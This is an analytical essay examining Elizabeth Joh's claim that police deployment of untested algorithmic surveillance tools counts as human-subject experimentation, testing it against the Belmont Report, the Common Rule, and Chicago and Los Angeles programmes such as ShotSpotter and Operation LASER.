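# Elizabeth Joh's "Police Technology Experiments": new police surveillance tools as experiments on the public

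## Background: how police acquire surveillance tools, and how research on people is regulated

Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, argues in *Police Technology Experiments* that police departments experiment on human subjects when they adopt algorithmic surveillance tools that nobody has shown to work. She says these experiments lack the controls that would let a city learn from them and the ethical safeguards that researchers owe to the people they study. She argues that police should take on duties modelled on research ethics. The essay appeared in the Columbia Law Review Forum on 31 January 2025.

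Joh opens with the example of Santa Cruz, California. In 2011 Time magazine listed the city's predictive policing programme, which used software to forecast crime, among the best inventions of the year. In 2020 Santa Cruz became the first American city to ban the technology. It has since also dropped its licence-plate readers, supplied by the Atlanta company Flock Safety, according to KQED's *As Federal Surveillance Grows, Santa Cruz Axes Powerful License Plate Readers*. In both cases police used the tool on residents before the city decided against it, and Joh objects to that order of events.

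The tools she has in mind share two features. They draw on large stores of data, which police collect themselves or get from others, and they use algorithms to sort that data and produce inferences that officers can act on. Predictive policing software is one kind; face recognition and the automated analysis of social media are others. Joh keeps the word "algorithm" broad on purpose, so that it covers systems that learn patterns from data as well as systems that follow rules somebody wrote out by hand. (One of her main cases, from Los Angeles, turns on a points tally that an analyst could do on paper.)

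Police have long kept files on people, but they can now collect data on more people and learn more from it. People leave a record when they send a text, pay a toll or buy groceries, and those records were of little use to police until software could sift them. With that software, a department can scan a whole population without suspecting anyone in particular, or follow one person across many parts of life.

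### Why the tools spread

The first of Joh's four reasons is constitutional law. The Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures by government, offers little protection for what people show in public, such as their faces, or share with a company, such as their purchases. The Supreme Court has extended the protection in some cases. In *Riley v. California* (2014) it held that police need a warrant to search the phone of a person they arrest, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it held that they need one to get a phone company's records of where a phone has been. How much further the protection goes is unsettled, and in the meantime police can gather a great deal without a warrant or any suspicion. Joh also looks outside constitutional law for a standard because a tool can do harm for years without breaching the Fourth Amendment.

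Changing ideas about policing, tight budgets and federal money have also encouraged police to acquire surveillance tools. Reformers in the 1980s favoured community policing, which stressed residents' views and solving problems, but over the next two decades doubts grew about whether it reduced crime. The recession of 2008 then cut local budgets, and prediction looked like a way to do more with less. Charlie Beck, then chief of detectives in Los Angeles, and Colleen McCue made this case in a 2009 article in the magazine *Police Chief* on what police could learn from Wal-Mart and Amazon. The president of Persistent Surveillance Systems, an aerial surveillance firm, boasted that its whole system cost less than one police helicopter and watched 10,000 times the area. Much of the money for data-driven policing comes from the federal government, through grants, shares of seized property and direct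 transfers of equipment. Chicago's police had $3.8 million in federal funding for the risk list that Joh examines, according to her earlier article, *Reckless Automation in Policing* (2022).

Most police departments cannot build their own surveillance systems, so they buy them. Palantir sells data analysis, Axon sells body cameras and storage for the footage, and Geolitica (formerly PredPol) sold predictive policing software. A police contract can bring a firm years of steady public revenue, so firms offer departments free trials, heavy discounts and help with funding applications and bidding rules. Joh worries that the seller ends up making choices about design and use that the police or the public should make. These choices can also be hard to inspect. Defendants, for example, have struggled to see the source code of the privately made DNA software that identified them as suspects. Since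 the essay came out, the largest vendors have widened their product ranges, so a department that accepts a free trial of one product is probably dealing with a firm that sells several others. Stanley and Yu (2026), in *Surveillance Profits and the Police*, a white paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, describe how Axon and Flock ended their partnership in early 2025 and now compete in plate readers, cameras, drones, emergency-call services and real-time crime centres.

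The fourth reason is that police use of these tools is lightly regulated. Congress has passed no comprehensive law on it. At least 16 states had statutes on licence-plate readers by 2022. In a 2020 study, Mailyn Fidler counted 14 local governments with formal controls on police surveillance technology, in a country with about 18,000 law enforcement agencies.

By late 2026 public resistance to police surveillance tools had grown a good deal, and the rules remained patchy. Flock has more than 120,000 cameras across the country, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026), and in Reynoldsburg, Ohio, internal investigators found that one officer had used the technology over 40 times to track a former partner. An audit in San Francisco found nearly 300 improper searches on behalf of federal and out-of-state agencies, according to Axios' *Behind the Flock backlash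 in San Francisco* (2026). Some of the new limits have come from Flock itself, which in August made misuse detection compulsory for all customers and cut its default storage time from 30 days to a week in some places. Cities that cancel do not always give up the technology. Denver dropped Flock in February and turned to Axon, with new rules on storage and sharing, and Flock's chief executive says in NPR's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* that the firm will gain seven times as many customers this year as it loses. Hundreds of departments also run real-time crime centres, which combine many streams of data, and many of these centres now rely on AI software such as Axon's Fusus, according to KQED's *Flock Is Catching Flak* (2026). Drones face a firmer check in California, where a 2021 law requires police to get a local board's approval for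 "military equipment", including drones. Ortiz (2026), in *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state*, describes the packed hearing in October at which San Francisco's police sought permission to fly drones for investigations, training and "community outreach".

### The rules for research on people

Joh takes her model for a better order of events from medicine, where the rules for research on people grew partly out of scandal. In 1972 reporters exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had offered 600 Black men treatment for "bad blood", along with meals, medical examinations and burial insurance. The service did not tell the men that its real purpose was to observe the effects of untreated syphilis. It kept them from effective treatment long after that treatment had become generally available, to avoid interrupting the study.

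Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, which created a commission to identify the ethical principles behind research on people. The commission deliberated for nearly four years and published the Belmont Report in 1979. Earlier codes existed, including the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed the trials of doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The commission found that the specific rules in such codes sometimes conflict and are often hard to apply, so it set out three broader principles and drew a practical duty from each. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes the official text as *Read the Belmont Report*.

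Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own choices, and protecting those who are less able to. Researchers must therefore obtain informed consent. Subjects must receive adequate information, including the purpose and risks of the research, understand it, and agree freely, with the chance to withdraw at any time. Researchers may withhold some information when disclosure would ruin the study, but only if the hidden risks are minimal and there is a plan to tell subjects afterwards where appropriate. The commission was wary of consent given under pressure from people in authority, especially where sanctions are possible, and this concern also applies to encounters with the police.

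Beneficence is the obligation to avoid harm, maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms. It requires a systematic assessment of risks and benefits before the research begins. Reviewers first ask whether the assumptions behind the research are valid. They then consider how likely and how severe each harm would be, including physical, psychological, legal, social and economic harms. They also look for safer ways to get the same knowledge. The commission also asks whether the study needs human subjects at all.

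The principle of justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets the benefits, and it requires investigators to select subjects fairly. The commission's own example was Tuskegee, where researchers used poor, rural Black men to study a disease that was not confined to them. Investigators should not pick a group because its members are close at hand or easy to manipulate, but they may pick it for reasons directly related to the problem they are studying. A police department can therefore reply that it puts a gun-violence tool where the shootings are. That reply does not settle whether the choice is fair, because the commission also asked whether it is right to place further burdens on people who already carry many. Joh makes the same point about neighbourhoods with a long history of both neglect and heavy-handed treatment by police.

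The Belmont Report sets out principles, and the enforceable rules are in the Common Rule, a regulation that federal agencies first issued in 1991 and updated in 2018. It covers federally funded research on human subjects. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to add to generalisable knowledge, and a human subject as a living person about whom an investigator obtains either information by intervening or interacting with that person, or identifiable private information. An institutional review board (IRB) must approve a covered study before it starts. The board checks whether the likely benefits justify the risks and whether the arrangements for consent are adequate.

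Little of this regulation currently binds the police. The Common Rule excludes certain data collection for criminal investigations, and the Belmont commission held that a procedure is not research merely because it is new.

### From "reckless automation" to "experiments"

Joh cited the exclusion for criminal investigations in a footnote to the 2022 article, where she first drew the comparison. The article came out of a symposium that the Berkeley Technology Law Journal held in 2021, and it responded to a debate in which critics of algorithms were asking for better training data, open source code or a right to an explanation. She wrote that these are all ways of fixing machines, and she wanted to start with the people the machines are used on. Joh called the problem "reckless automation", using "reckless" in its criminal-law sense of consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable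 risk.

Conscious disregard of a risk is a demanding standard, and it is not clear that Joh's evidence meets it. One of the article's two examples is Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested in 2020, in front of his wife and daughter, after a face recognition search wrongly linked him to a theft of watches. He spent the night in jail. A federal study in 2019 had found that algorithms in the software were markedly less accurate on African-American and Asian faces than on white ones. The risk was therefore real, but the article gives no evidence that the Detroit officers knew about it, and they could not have consciously disregarded a risk they didn't know about.

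Joh noted that Los Angeles police already borrowed medical language, calling the time officers spent at a predicted hotspot a "dosage". But she said that police automation is not literally equivalent to a medical or psychological experiment, and that the technical side of IRB review should not carry over directly to policing. She looked to research ethics for questions that departments rarely asked: whether the community had agreed to a new tool or even heard of it, whether the benefits outweighed the harms, and whether the burden fell unfairly.

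Joh was making the claim more firmly by 7 December 2023, when she gave a talk at the University of California, Berkeley, under the title she later gave the essay. In the talk's abstract, *Police Technology Experiments*, Joh (2023) wrote that tools police pilot "function as technology experiments on communities". She argued that they count as experiments because they expose people to possible harm for the sake of more effective policing, a benefit that is usually unproven. She added that traditional legal analysis is poorly suited to dealing with harms to groups.

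Joh's 2025 essay defines a police technology experiment as an unproven use of an automated system by the police "for surveillance and intervention on human subjects". The test is whether a department is using a tool to find out if it works, instead of applying one that others had already proved. Joh cites some support from the White House, which warned in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights that certain novel uses of AI on sensitive data might count as human subject experimentation. The White House named criminal justice as a sensitive area but, as Joh notes, did not work out what that would mean for police.

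The essay then works through three cases, two from Chicago and one from Los Angeles. It keeps Chicago's risk list from the 2022 article but omits the Detroit arrest, perhaps because one wrongful arrest is hard to present as an experiment with a hypothesis and a result. The earlier article ended with questions, while the essay ends with a procedure: a review before any live trial, a defined hypothesis and protocol during it, an evaluation afterwards, and an end to whatever fails. Joh also no longer relies on recklessness. She faults the police for harms they could have foreseen, which in criminal law is closer to negligence, so she doesn't have to show what anyone actually knew.

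## Is adopting an untested police tool an experiment on human subjects?

Joh moves from a claim about what police do to a claim about what they owe. She does not number her steps, but the argument seems to run like this:

1. A police department that uses an unproven tool to see whether it works is running an experiment.
2. The people the tool acts on are the subjects of that experiment.
3. Anyone who experiments on people owes them the Belmont duties: informed consent, a weighing of risks against benefits, and fair selection.
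4. So a department that adopts an unproven tool owes those duties to the people the tool acts on.

The conclusion follows only if "experiment" means the same thing throughout, and it is not clear that it does. In everyday speech, to experiment is to try something out, while in science it is to test a falsifiable hypothesis by gathering data under a fixed protocol. Joh describes the scientific kind, but her definition of a police technology experiment requires only that the use be unproven, so an experiment in the everyday sense is enough to meet it. She then judges police by the scientific standard. A sound experiment has a hypothesis that the department has adopted, a protocol it plans to follow and a measure of success or failure, and she finds that police usually have none of these.

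Joh concedes in a footnote that these are "not strictly scientific experiments" because police do not randomise. Randomising would mean assigning a tool to some people or places by lot, so that other influences on crime even out. The lack of randomisation is the smallest of the gaps, because researchers can still learn a good deal by comparing similar people or places. A more basic problem is that it is hard to say what a department is testing when it has no hypothesis, protocol or data.

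### Untested practice and research

The Belmont Report begins by distinguishing research from practice. It defines research as activity designed to test a hypothesis, permit conclusions and so contribute to generalisable knowledge. Practice mostly means interventions designed solely to benefit a particular patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success. A procedure is not research just because it is new, and the report notes that people often call a departure from standard practice "experimental" when they have not defined the word carefully.

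Suppose a department buys gunshot sensors and switches them on without ever deciding what would count as failure. It has designed nothing to test a hypothesis, so it is not doing research and does not have a researcher's duties. It is exempt because of the same defect Joh criticises. A more careful department that writes down a hypothesis and plans to publish its results would be doing research and would look like a candidate for ethics review, so the rule rewards carelessness.

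Medicine had the same loophole, and the commission that separated research from practice knew it. *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics* (Beauchamp and Saghai, 2012) traces the distinction to Senate hearings in 1973, where Jay Katz, a founder of bioethics, testified that doctors were increasingly labelling studies as therapy to avoid the guidelines. The commissioners were alarmed at how much ordinary care relied on treatments that nobody had properly validated, but Congress had asked them to protect research subjects, not patients. One commissioner, Robert Cooke, said that a law reaching into medical practice would never have got out of committee. An early draft gave professional bodies a duty to develop ways of appraising poorly validated techniques already in use, but the commission cut that passage from the final report. The distinction therefore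 reflects the limits of the commission's mandate as well as its view of where the danger lay, and police cannot treat it as evidence that untested practice is safe.

In the published report, the commission still says that radically new procedures should be formally studied at an early stage to determine whether they are safe and effective, and that medical practice committees should insist on this for major innovations. This gives Joh a better argument than the one set out above. A police department that makes a major change at other people's risk ought to study the change formally, and formal study of people carries the Belmont duties. The department therefore ought to take on those duties, even if it has not yet done anything that counts as research. This version also fits Joh's wording, since she says we can "borrow" the term "experiment" from science because its emphasis on well-designed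 testing is helpful. On that reading, she is proposing a standard for police to meet, and the objection that they do not meet the definition of research only restates her complaint.

A police chief might still answer that policing is a kind of practice that burdens some people for the good of others. The commission held that such practice needs no review as research, and gave the example of vaccination, which protects the public as well as the patient. But practice also requires a reasonable expectation of success. A vaccine in ordinary use has been through trials, while a department that adopts an unproven tool may have little more than the vendor's word that it works.

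### Who counts as a subject

The Common Rule makes these ideas enforceable, but it supports Joh's argument less than her use of its vocabulary suggests. Under HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, someone counts as a human subject only if the investigator who obtains the information is "conducting research". Residents are therefore legally human subjects only if the police are conducting research, so Joh's claim that residents are subjects depends on her claim that the police are experimenting.

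If we set that aside, some of the people in Joh's cases fit the legal definition of a human subject well. An officer who stops a man in the street and files a card about him has interacted with him and obtained information. A woman who lives under a gunshot sensor is a harder case, because the system may record nothing about her even though it changes how often armed officers arrive on her street and what they expect to find there. Under the rule, changing someone's environment for research purposes is an intervention, but she becomes a subject only if the investigator gets information about her through that change. The legal definition is about individuals, whereas Joh is concerned with harm to communities.

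The rule mostly applies to federally funded research, so it doesn't cover even a flawless trial that a city runs with its own money. The revised rule also excludes some police work from its definition of research, namely the collection and analysis of information or records, by or for a criminal justice agency, for legally authorised activities "solely for criminal justice or criminal investigative purposes".

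This exclusion is at § 46.102(l)(3). Joh cited it in 2022 as § 46.101(l)(4), which in the current text is a transitional provision about older studies. Her 2025 essay takes its definition of research from § 46.102(l) but does not mention the exclusion in the same paragraph. The omission is unfortunate, because no other provision counts so directly against her argument and she could have replied to it.

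One reply is that a university team evaluating a police tool to publish general findings is not acting "solely" for criminal justice purposes, so its work probably falls outside the exclusion. It is also doubtful whether the exclusion, which is for collecting and analysing information, covers a visit to someone's home because of a risk score.

The exclusion is also recent. UNC Research's *Final (Revised) Common Rule*, a summary for university researchers, lists the removal of certain activities from the definition of research among the changes made in the 2017 revision. That revision took effect in July 2018, when Chicago's risk list had been running for six years and Los Angeles's Operation LASER for seven. It also does not govern the Justice Department, which pays for much research on policing. The department's research agency, the National Institute of Justice, tells grant recipients that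 the department has not signed the revised rule and that its own regulation, 28 C.F.R. part 46, applies instead. Guidance from the University of Washington identifies that regulation as the pre-2018 Common Rule. Researchers with Justice Department funding therefore cannot rely on the new exclusion for that work, although Meyer (2020) notes in *There Oughta Be a Law* that the department said it intended to join the revised rule.

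None of this settles what police owe to the people they watch. Private funding does not make a dangerous drug trial safer. In 2015, regulators proposed extending the Common Rule to some privately funded clinical trials, but they dropped the idea in the final revision. According to Meyer, between 74% and 90% of institutions historically chose to apply the rule to all their research, whoever funded it. A police department could make a similar choice. The legal objection shows that the Common Rule does not already bind police, but Joh does not claim that it does.

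### Duties without consent

Consent is a more serious difficulty. A research subject can decline to take part or withdraw at any time, but a resident cannot opt out of a police risk score. If residents could opt out, people planning a shooting could too, and they would have more reason to do so. The interests also differ, since a doctor running a trial may hope that the treatment helps the patient, whereas some police tools succeed when the person they identify goes to jail.

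The commission advised that major innovations should go into formal research, which is the best support Joh has in the report. But in a footnote to that advice, the commission says that the problems of social experimentation may differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioural research. It "specifically declines to make any policy determination" on the subject and leaves the matter to a successor body. Joh does not discuss the footnote. It doesn't defeat her argument, but it means she cannot rely on the commission's authority for the extension to policing and has to defend it on its merits.

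The commission's principles offer some defense of police acting without consent. The commission wrote that respecting people's autonomy means not obstructing their actions "unless they are clearly detrimental to others". Police therefore never needed consent from someone they had good reason to think was harming other people. In such cases the law requires something else in place of consent, such as reasonable suspicion for a brief stop or a warrant for a search. But many of the tools Joh describes are used before there is any suspicion, to scan a whole population or rank people by what they might do. The people these tools pick out have not agreed to anything, and may have done nothing that would excuse the police from asking. The comparison with research seems strongest for these tools, and much weaker for a tool that police use only under a warrant.

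If individual consent is impossible, it needs a substitute, and the obvious one is a city council vote, which gives a tool public authority and forces the department to explain itself. But consent in research protects the individual against a majority that would gain at his expense, and a citywide vote could let that majority decide. If the sensors go up in only a few neighbourhoods, most voters will never live under one. Asking only the residents of those neighbourhoods is fairer, though they will disagree, and some will want any tool that might stop the shootings.

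Another model is Belmont's approach to people who cannot consent for themselves, such as young children. Researchers seek permission from a third party who is likely to understand the person's situation and act in that person's interest, and who should be able to observe the research and withdraw the person from it. An independent body with the power to observe a police trial of a new tool and stop it would be a rough equivalent. The comparison is imperfect because the residents are competent adults who can speak for themselves, but such a body could at least protect people whom a majority would be willing to burden.

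Joh's 2025 essay mentions informed consent to research only once, in a footnote describing the federal regulations. In her 2022 article, she did ask about the community's agreement. The later essay quotes the principle of respect for persons but draws no definite duty from it. Joh relies instead on weighing harms against benefits and asking who bears the burden. That may be prudent, because a department can do both without anyone's permission. But in practice she applies only two of the three Belmont principles, and does not apply respect for persons, the principle that most sharply separates a research subject from someone who is merely experimented on.

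Even the two that remain need some adapting. When a review board weighs risks under the Common Rule, it considers the importance of the expected knowledge as well as the benefits to subjects. This supports Joh's argument, because a trial with no design produces almost no knowledge to weigh against its risks. But boards are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge, including effects on public policy. For a surveillance tool, those may be the effects that matter most. A six-month trial of cameras might do little harm, but keeping them permanently changes what it is like to walk down the street, and a board that strictly followed the federal criteria would have to ignore that change.

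### The White House Blueprint

Joh supports her claim that the comparison "is not far-fetched" with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). According to Joh, the uses of AI that might count as human subject experimentation include those where the algorithm is still changing and the science behind the application is not well established. Much predictive policing would fit that description. For uses that might count as experimentation, the Blueprint suggests heightened review by an organisation's own compliance bodies, under ethics rules.

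The Blueprint is a weak authority, though. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said that it was non-binding, that it was not US government policy, and that its principles were not intended to limit any lawful activity of law enforcement. The Office also said that telling people about a system may be inappropriate when police need to protect their sources and methods. The Blueprint created no duties for police, so none lapsed when the administration that published it left office on 20 January 2025, eleven days before Joh's essay appeared. The document is now on the archived Biden White House website.

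Other passages in the document support Joh's argument better than the one about experimentation. The office called for testing systems before deployment, evaluating them independently, making the results public where possible, and keeping the option not to deploy a system or to withdraw it. It also called for assessing the potential harms of surveillance technologies before use. These recommendations are close to what Joh asks of police, and they do not depend on calling anything an experiment.

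### Three hard cases

It is worth trying Joh's definition on cases she does not discuss.

Take a tool that worked in one city and then moves to another. Joh contrasts testing a new tool with applying "an already-proven tool", which suggests that the second city is not experimenting. But her definition speaks of an unproven *use*, and the use may well be unproven in the new place. A model that learned from one city's arrest records has partly learned how that city's officers make arrests. Medicine has a close parallel in off-label prescribing, where a doctor uses a drug for a purpose other than the one it has been validated for, and Beauchamp and Saghai list this among the problems that troubled the commission. The sensible answer is that the second city needs a smaller test, aimed at whatever differs between the two places. To say how small, one would need a standard for "proven", and Joh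 does not give one. (The Belmont commissioners never settled when a treatment counts as validated either.)

If a department runs the software only on old recordings, without sending officers to the alerts, there is no intervention, so this seems not to be a police technology experiment in Joh's sense. The Common Rule is broader, because using identifiable private information can be enough to make someone a human subject, although it exempts some research on information that is publicly available or that the investigator records without identities. Joh's narrower definition is probably right for her purpose. Tests on old recordings are the kind of safer alternative that reviewers should look for under the Belmont Report, and it would be perverse to burden them as heavily as live trials. Old audio can show whether software tells gunshots from fireworks, but not whether sending officers to the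 alerts reduces shootings, or how those officers will treat the people they meet.

The strongest counterexample to Joh's definition involves no software. Suppose a police chief floods six blocks with officers every Friday night and has them stop anyone who lingers. The tactic is untested, the residents have not agreed to it, and it could harm them as much as any algorithm does. Joh's definition excludes it because it uses no automated system, but the argument does not depend on automation, so if an unproven tool makes residents experimental subjects, an unproven tactic does too.

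The argument therefore applies to all untested policing unless algorithms differ in some relevant way. Joh identifies some differences, including the tools' wider reach and the influence of vendors. A score can also look more objective than it is. These are good reasons to examine algorithms first, but they don't justify exempting other untested practices, such as the Friday patrols.

The wider conclusion would be impractical without a threshold, since no department could send every new shift pattern to a review board. The Belmont Report suggests one when it refers to "major" innovations and "radically new" procedures. The Common Rule has another in minimal risk, meaning risk no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life. Applying that standard to policing would require care, because where police stops are already common, another stop might count as minimal risk, and the most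 heavily policed residents would get the least protection.

If the patrols that a new tool would replace are also untested, requiring proof only for new tools protects old practices that may be worse. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher on the commission's staff, suspected that Congress had wrongly assumed research to be riskier than normal practice. Police reformers could similarly question the assumption that a well-designed trial of new software is riskier than normal policing.

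### Lawful tools that do not work

Despite these difficulties, the idea of an experiment lets Joh raise an objection that privacy law and the Fourth Amendment do not. Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), a traffic stop with a legal ground is lawful whatever the officer's real motive. So when a false gunshot alert brings officers to a corner, they can find some other lawful reason to stop the people standing there. If each stop has its own legal ground, a court that reviews them one at a time may find nothing wrong, even after thousands of false alerts. Joh can ask what residents got in return for all those stops. If they got nothing, the city has no justification for continuing, and it can conclude this without finding a constitutional violation. She adds that police tried these tools on communities in ways they would never test equipment critical to their own safety.

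The objection works only against tools that fail. A camera network that tracked every resident without error and cut crime might easily pass a test of effectiveness. The case against it would have to rest on privacy and civil liberties.

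## Three programmes judged as experiments: Chicago's risk list, Chicago's gunshot sensors and Los Angeles's Operation LASER

Joh offers three programmes as examples of tools that failed. She finds no properly stated hypothesis behind any of them, so she supplies one for each and asks whether the results supported it. She argues both that the police ran each programme too badly for anyone to tell whether it worked and that it did not work. These claims are in tension, because bad records make failure as hard to prove as success.

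### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

From 2012 to 2019 the Chicago police scored people by their risk of shooting someone or being shot within the next 18 months. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the model and calculated the scores, which ran up to 500. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the fifth version used eight facts about a person, including age at the latest arrest, gang affiliation, past injuries from shootings and assaults, and arrests for violence, weapons and drugs. Everyone the police had arrested for any reason in the previous four years got a score, a total of 399,412 people by July 2018. Gunshot victims with no arrest record got no score, because the police had no identification number for them.

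A high score was one of several factors that could lead to a home visit, which the police called a "custom notification". An officer delivered a letter that described the person's record and warned of the consequences of further violence. In theory, the officer also offered social services. A person who had been visited could face harsher charges if arrested later.

Joh suggests that the hypothesis behind Chicago's risk list was perhaps that early intervention with high-risk people would reduce gun violence more than other kinds of policing. As evidence that it did not, she cites a study of the 2013 pilot by researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. The pilot list named 426 people, and its model was much cruder than the later ones. The pilot model counted only a person's links to homicide victims through shared arrests, either directly or through one other person.

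The police were unwilling to choose names at random, so Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, built a comparison group from 17,754 people who had at least one such link but were not on the list. Some of them had risk scores as high as those of people on the list, partly because police staff had vetted the names by hand. The researchers weighted this group to resemble the listed people in age, race, police record and, as closely as they could, risk score, then compared the two groups' outcomes over a year.

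People on the list were no less likely than similar unlisted people to become victims of a shooting or a homicide. Homicides in the city fell by about four a month after the list came out, but the researchers found drops at least as large when they tested each of the six previous months as the start date. A city-wide effect would have been hard to detect anyway, because only three of that year's 405 homicide victims were on the list, and saving all three would have cut the total by less than 1%.

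The pilot therefore failed on Joh's hypothesis, but Saunders and colleagues concluded that the list may have helped to solve shootings without preventing them, which Joh reports in a footnote. The police were 2.88 times as likely to arrest a listed person for a shooting as a comparable unlisted one, and they told the researchers that after a shooting they looked at the people on the list as possible suspects. If the department had set out in 2013 to solve more shootings, the same study would count as some support for the list.

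The arrest result would be weak evidence that the list helped solve crimes. The estimate depends on nine arrests among the listed people and five in the matched group, and it was the only significant difference among the five gun-violence outcomes the researchers tested. An arrest is not a conviction, and detectives who start from a list of suspects may arrest more people on it whether or not those people committed the crimes. Anyone who now called the list a success at solving crimes would be choosing the hypothesis after seeing the result. Joh also chose her hypothesis afterwards, although it is closer to the pilot's stated aim of reducing gun violence.

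The pilot hardly tested the home visits she describes, which is a more serious problem for her verdict. District commanders had no specific guidance on what to do with the names. The researchers watched 48 presentations at police management meetings, and in more than two-thirds of them nobody mentioned the list. Only one of the city's 22 districts delivered formal notification letters, which reached fewer than 5% of the people listed. Elsewhere, commanders mostly told officers to make contact with listed people, and Saunders and colleagues doubted whether this was a prevention strategy. Their result could mean either that the idea does not work or that the police never really tried it.

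The result also doesn't carry over to the later versions, which used different inputs. Joh's complaint about how the police ran the programme is strong here. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that nobody had evaluated versions two to five. When RAND published its report on the first version, the police announced that they were already using the fifth. They then left the scores unchanged from August 2016 to January 2019. One district commander guessed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the police had confirmed only 16.3% as members.

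The advisory is weaker evidence about the model itself. Joh quotes its description of the scores as "unreliable", but the office explained in a footnote that it meant the scores were not an adequate basis for police operations and was not using the word in its statistical sense. The office also found that data errors affected only a small percentage of people. It reported no test of whether people with high scores went on to shoot someone or be shot.

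### ShotSpotter in Chicago

Chicago tried gunshot detection in 2003 and later judged it too expensive and ineffective, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). ShotSpotter's sensors arrived in parts of four police districts in 2012. In 2018 the city signed a three-year, $33 million contract to cover twelve districts.

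The system's microphones are mounted on buildings and street lights. When they pick up a bang, software estimates where it came from by comparing the time and angle at which the sound reached each microphone. A reviewer at the company listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police, who respond as they would to a gun crime in progress. The hypothesis Joh identifies is that using these alerts to direct officers will reduce gun violence.

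The inspector general's staff counted 50,176 alerts that sent officers out between January 2020 and May 2021. For 4,556 of them, or 9.1%, the police recorded evidence of a gun-related crime. Excluding alerts with no recorded outcome raises the share to 10.9%. Staff could match only 1,056 alerts, or 2.1%, to a report of an investigatory stop, and officers recovered a gun during the stops that followed 152 of those alerts.

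Joh treats these figures as refuting the hypothesis, but they measure how often officers found something, not how many shootings took place. When officers find nothing, the noise may have been a firework, or someone may have fired a gun and left no trace. Deborah Witzburg, then deputy inspector general, said the study was "not about technological accuracy, it's about operational value", according to Reason's *Chicago Audit Finds ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence of Gun Crimes*.

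Sensors with a 9% yield could still reduce shootings if the police would otherwise have missed many of those 4,556 cases. This is possible, because a Brookings Institution study of Washington, DC, found that only 12.4% of gunfire incidents led to a 911 call. Even a 90% yield would be little evidence that the sensors helped if residents had already reported every shot.

The 2.1% is an odd measure of failure for Joh to use. She cites it as a poor result, but stops are also one of the harms she is worried about, and on this figure about 98% of alerts led to no recorded stop of anyone. (The true share of alerts that led to stops is probably higher than 2.1%, because officers often filed the stop under a different number from the alert.)

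To test her hypothesis, researchers would need to compare shootings in areas with sensors and in similar areas without them, before and after the sensors were installed. Chicago is well suited to this comparison because it introduced the sensors in stages and later shut them down. Comparing alerts with 911 calls about gunfire in the same districts would also help show what the sensors add to residents' reports.

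The inspector general's report summarises two studies of this kind from outside Chicago. In St Louis, Dennis Mares and Emily Blackburn found that after the sensors were installed, 911 calls about gunfire fell by about 30% and police responses to reported gunshots rose by 80% overall. They found no significant reduction in crime that they could attribute to the sensors. Mitchell Doucette and colleagues studied 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016 and found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. They could have missed a local effect, because they measured whole counties and the sensors may cover only some neighbourhoods.

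Even so, these studies support Joh's conclusion better than the yield per alert does. She cites Doucette and colleagues three times for background on how the technology is supposed to help police, but never mentions their findings. She also overstates the conclusion of the Chicago Office of Inspector General. She says the office found that the data did not bear out the hypothesis. The office actually concluded that the technology's value was "not clearly demonstrated by presently available data", and that the records might be too poor for a well-informed judgement either way.

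The evidence is stronger for Joh's point about how the sensors changed policing. The same office searched for stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match any alert, and read a sample of 72. In ten of them, officers who were not responding to a particular alert had cited an area's history of frequent alerts as a reason to stop or frisk someone. Only one of those ten stops led to an arrest. In another, a man had shouted obscenities at passing officers and had something heavy in his hoodie pocket. The officers cited the many alerts nearby as a reason to think it was a gun, patted him down and found no weapon. Ten reports cannot show how common the practice was, but they show that an alert could affect people who were nowhere near when it sounded.

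The city extended the contract in December 2020, eight months before the inspector general's findings came out. Joh dates the renewal to August 2021 and criticises the city for renewing the contract when the findings should have ended it. That criticism applies better to 2023, when Mayor Brandon Johnson's administration extended the contract again. The city let it expire in September 2024, after spending more than $53 million, and said within hours that it would look at other "first responder technology".

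### Operation LASER in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles police launched Operation LASER in their Newton area in 2011 and had extended it to 16 of the city's 21 police areas by 2018. One part of the programme sent extra patrols to places with a lot of gun crime. The other, which is the part Joh examines, ranked people as "chronic offenders". Analysts read arrest reports and the cards that officers fill in after street encounters, picked out people with some connection to violence or guns, and gave them points. The original formula appears in the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019):

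- 5 points for being a gang member
- 5 points for being on parole or probation
- 5 points for any earlier arrest with a handgun
- 5 points for any violent crime on the person's record
- 1 point for every "quality police contact" in the last two years

Officers could help create the scores they later acted on, because each card they filed after a stop added a point. A man who met all four of the five-point conditions would start with 20 points. If officers stopped him and filed a card once a fortnight, he would reach 46 in a year without having done anything new. A man who met none of the conditions would get 26 points from the same number of stops, and would outrank someone who met all four but had not been stopped. Each area put its twelve highest scorers on a list, and commanders assigned officers to follow them up with letters, home visits and parole checks.

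Joh has evidence that some did. The sociologist Sarah Brayne, whose fieldwork she cites, quotes an officer who planned to wait two weeks and then card the same man again, because "it's one point for every police contact". Department staff told the inspector general that the rule was stricter, and that a contact counted only if the card indicated that a gun was involved. That would rule out most of the stops in the example, but none of the documents they supplied defined the term. Records broke the points down by category for only 255 of the 637 people in the programme's database. Most of those 255 had fewer than five such contacts, while several had between 20 and 45. The loop was a flaw, but it probably does not explain how most people got onto the list.

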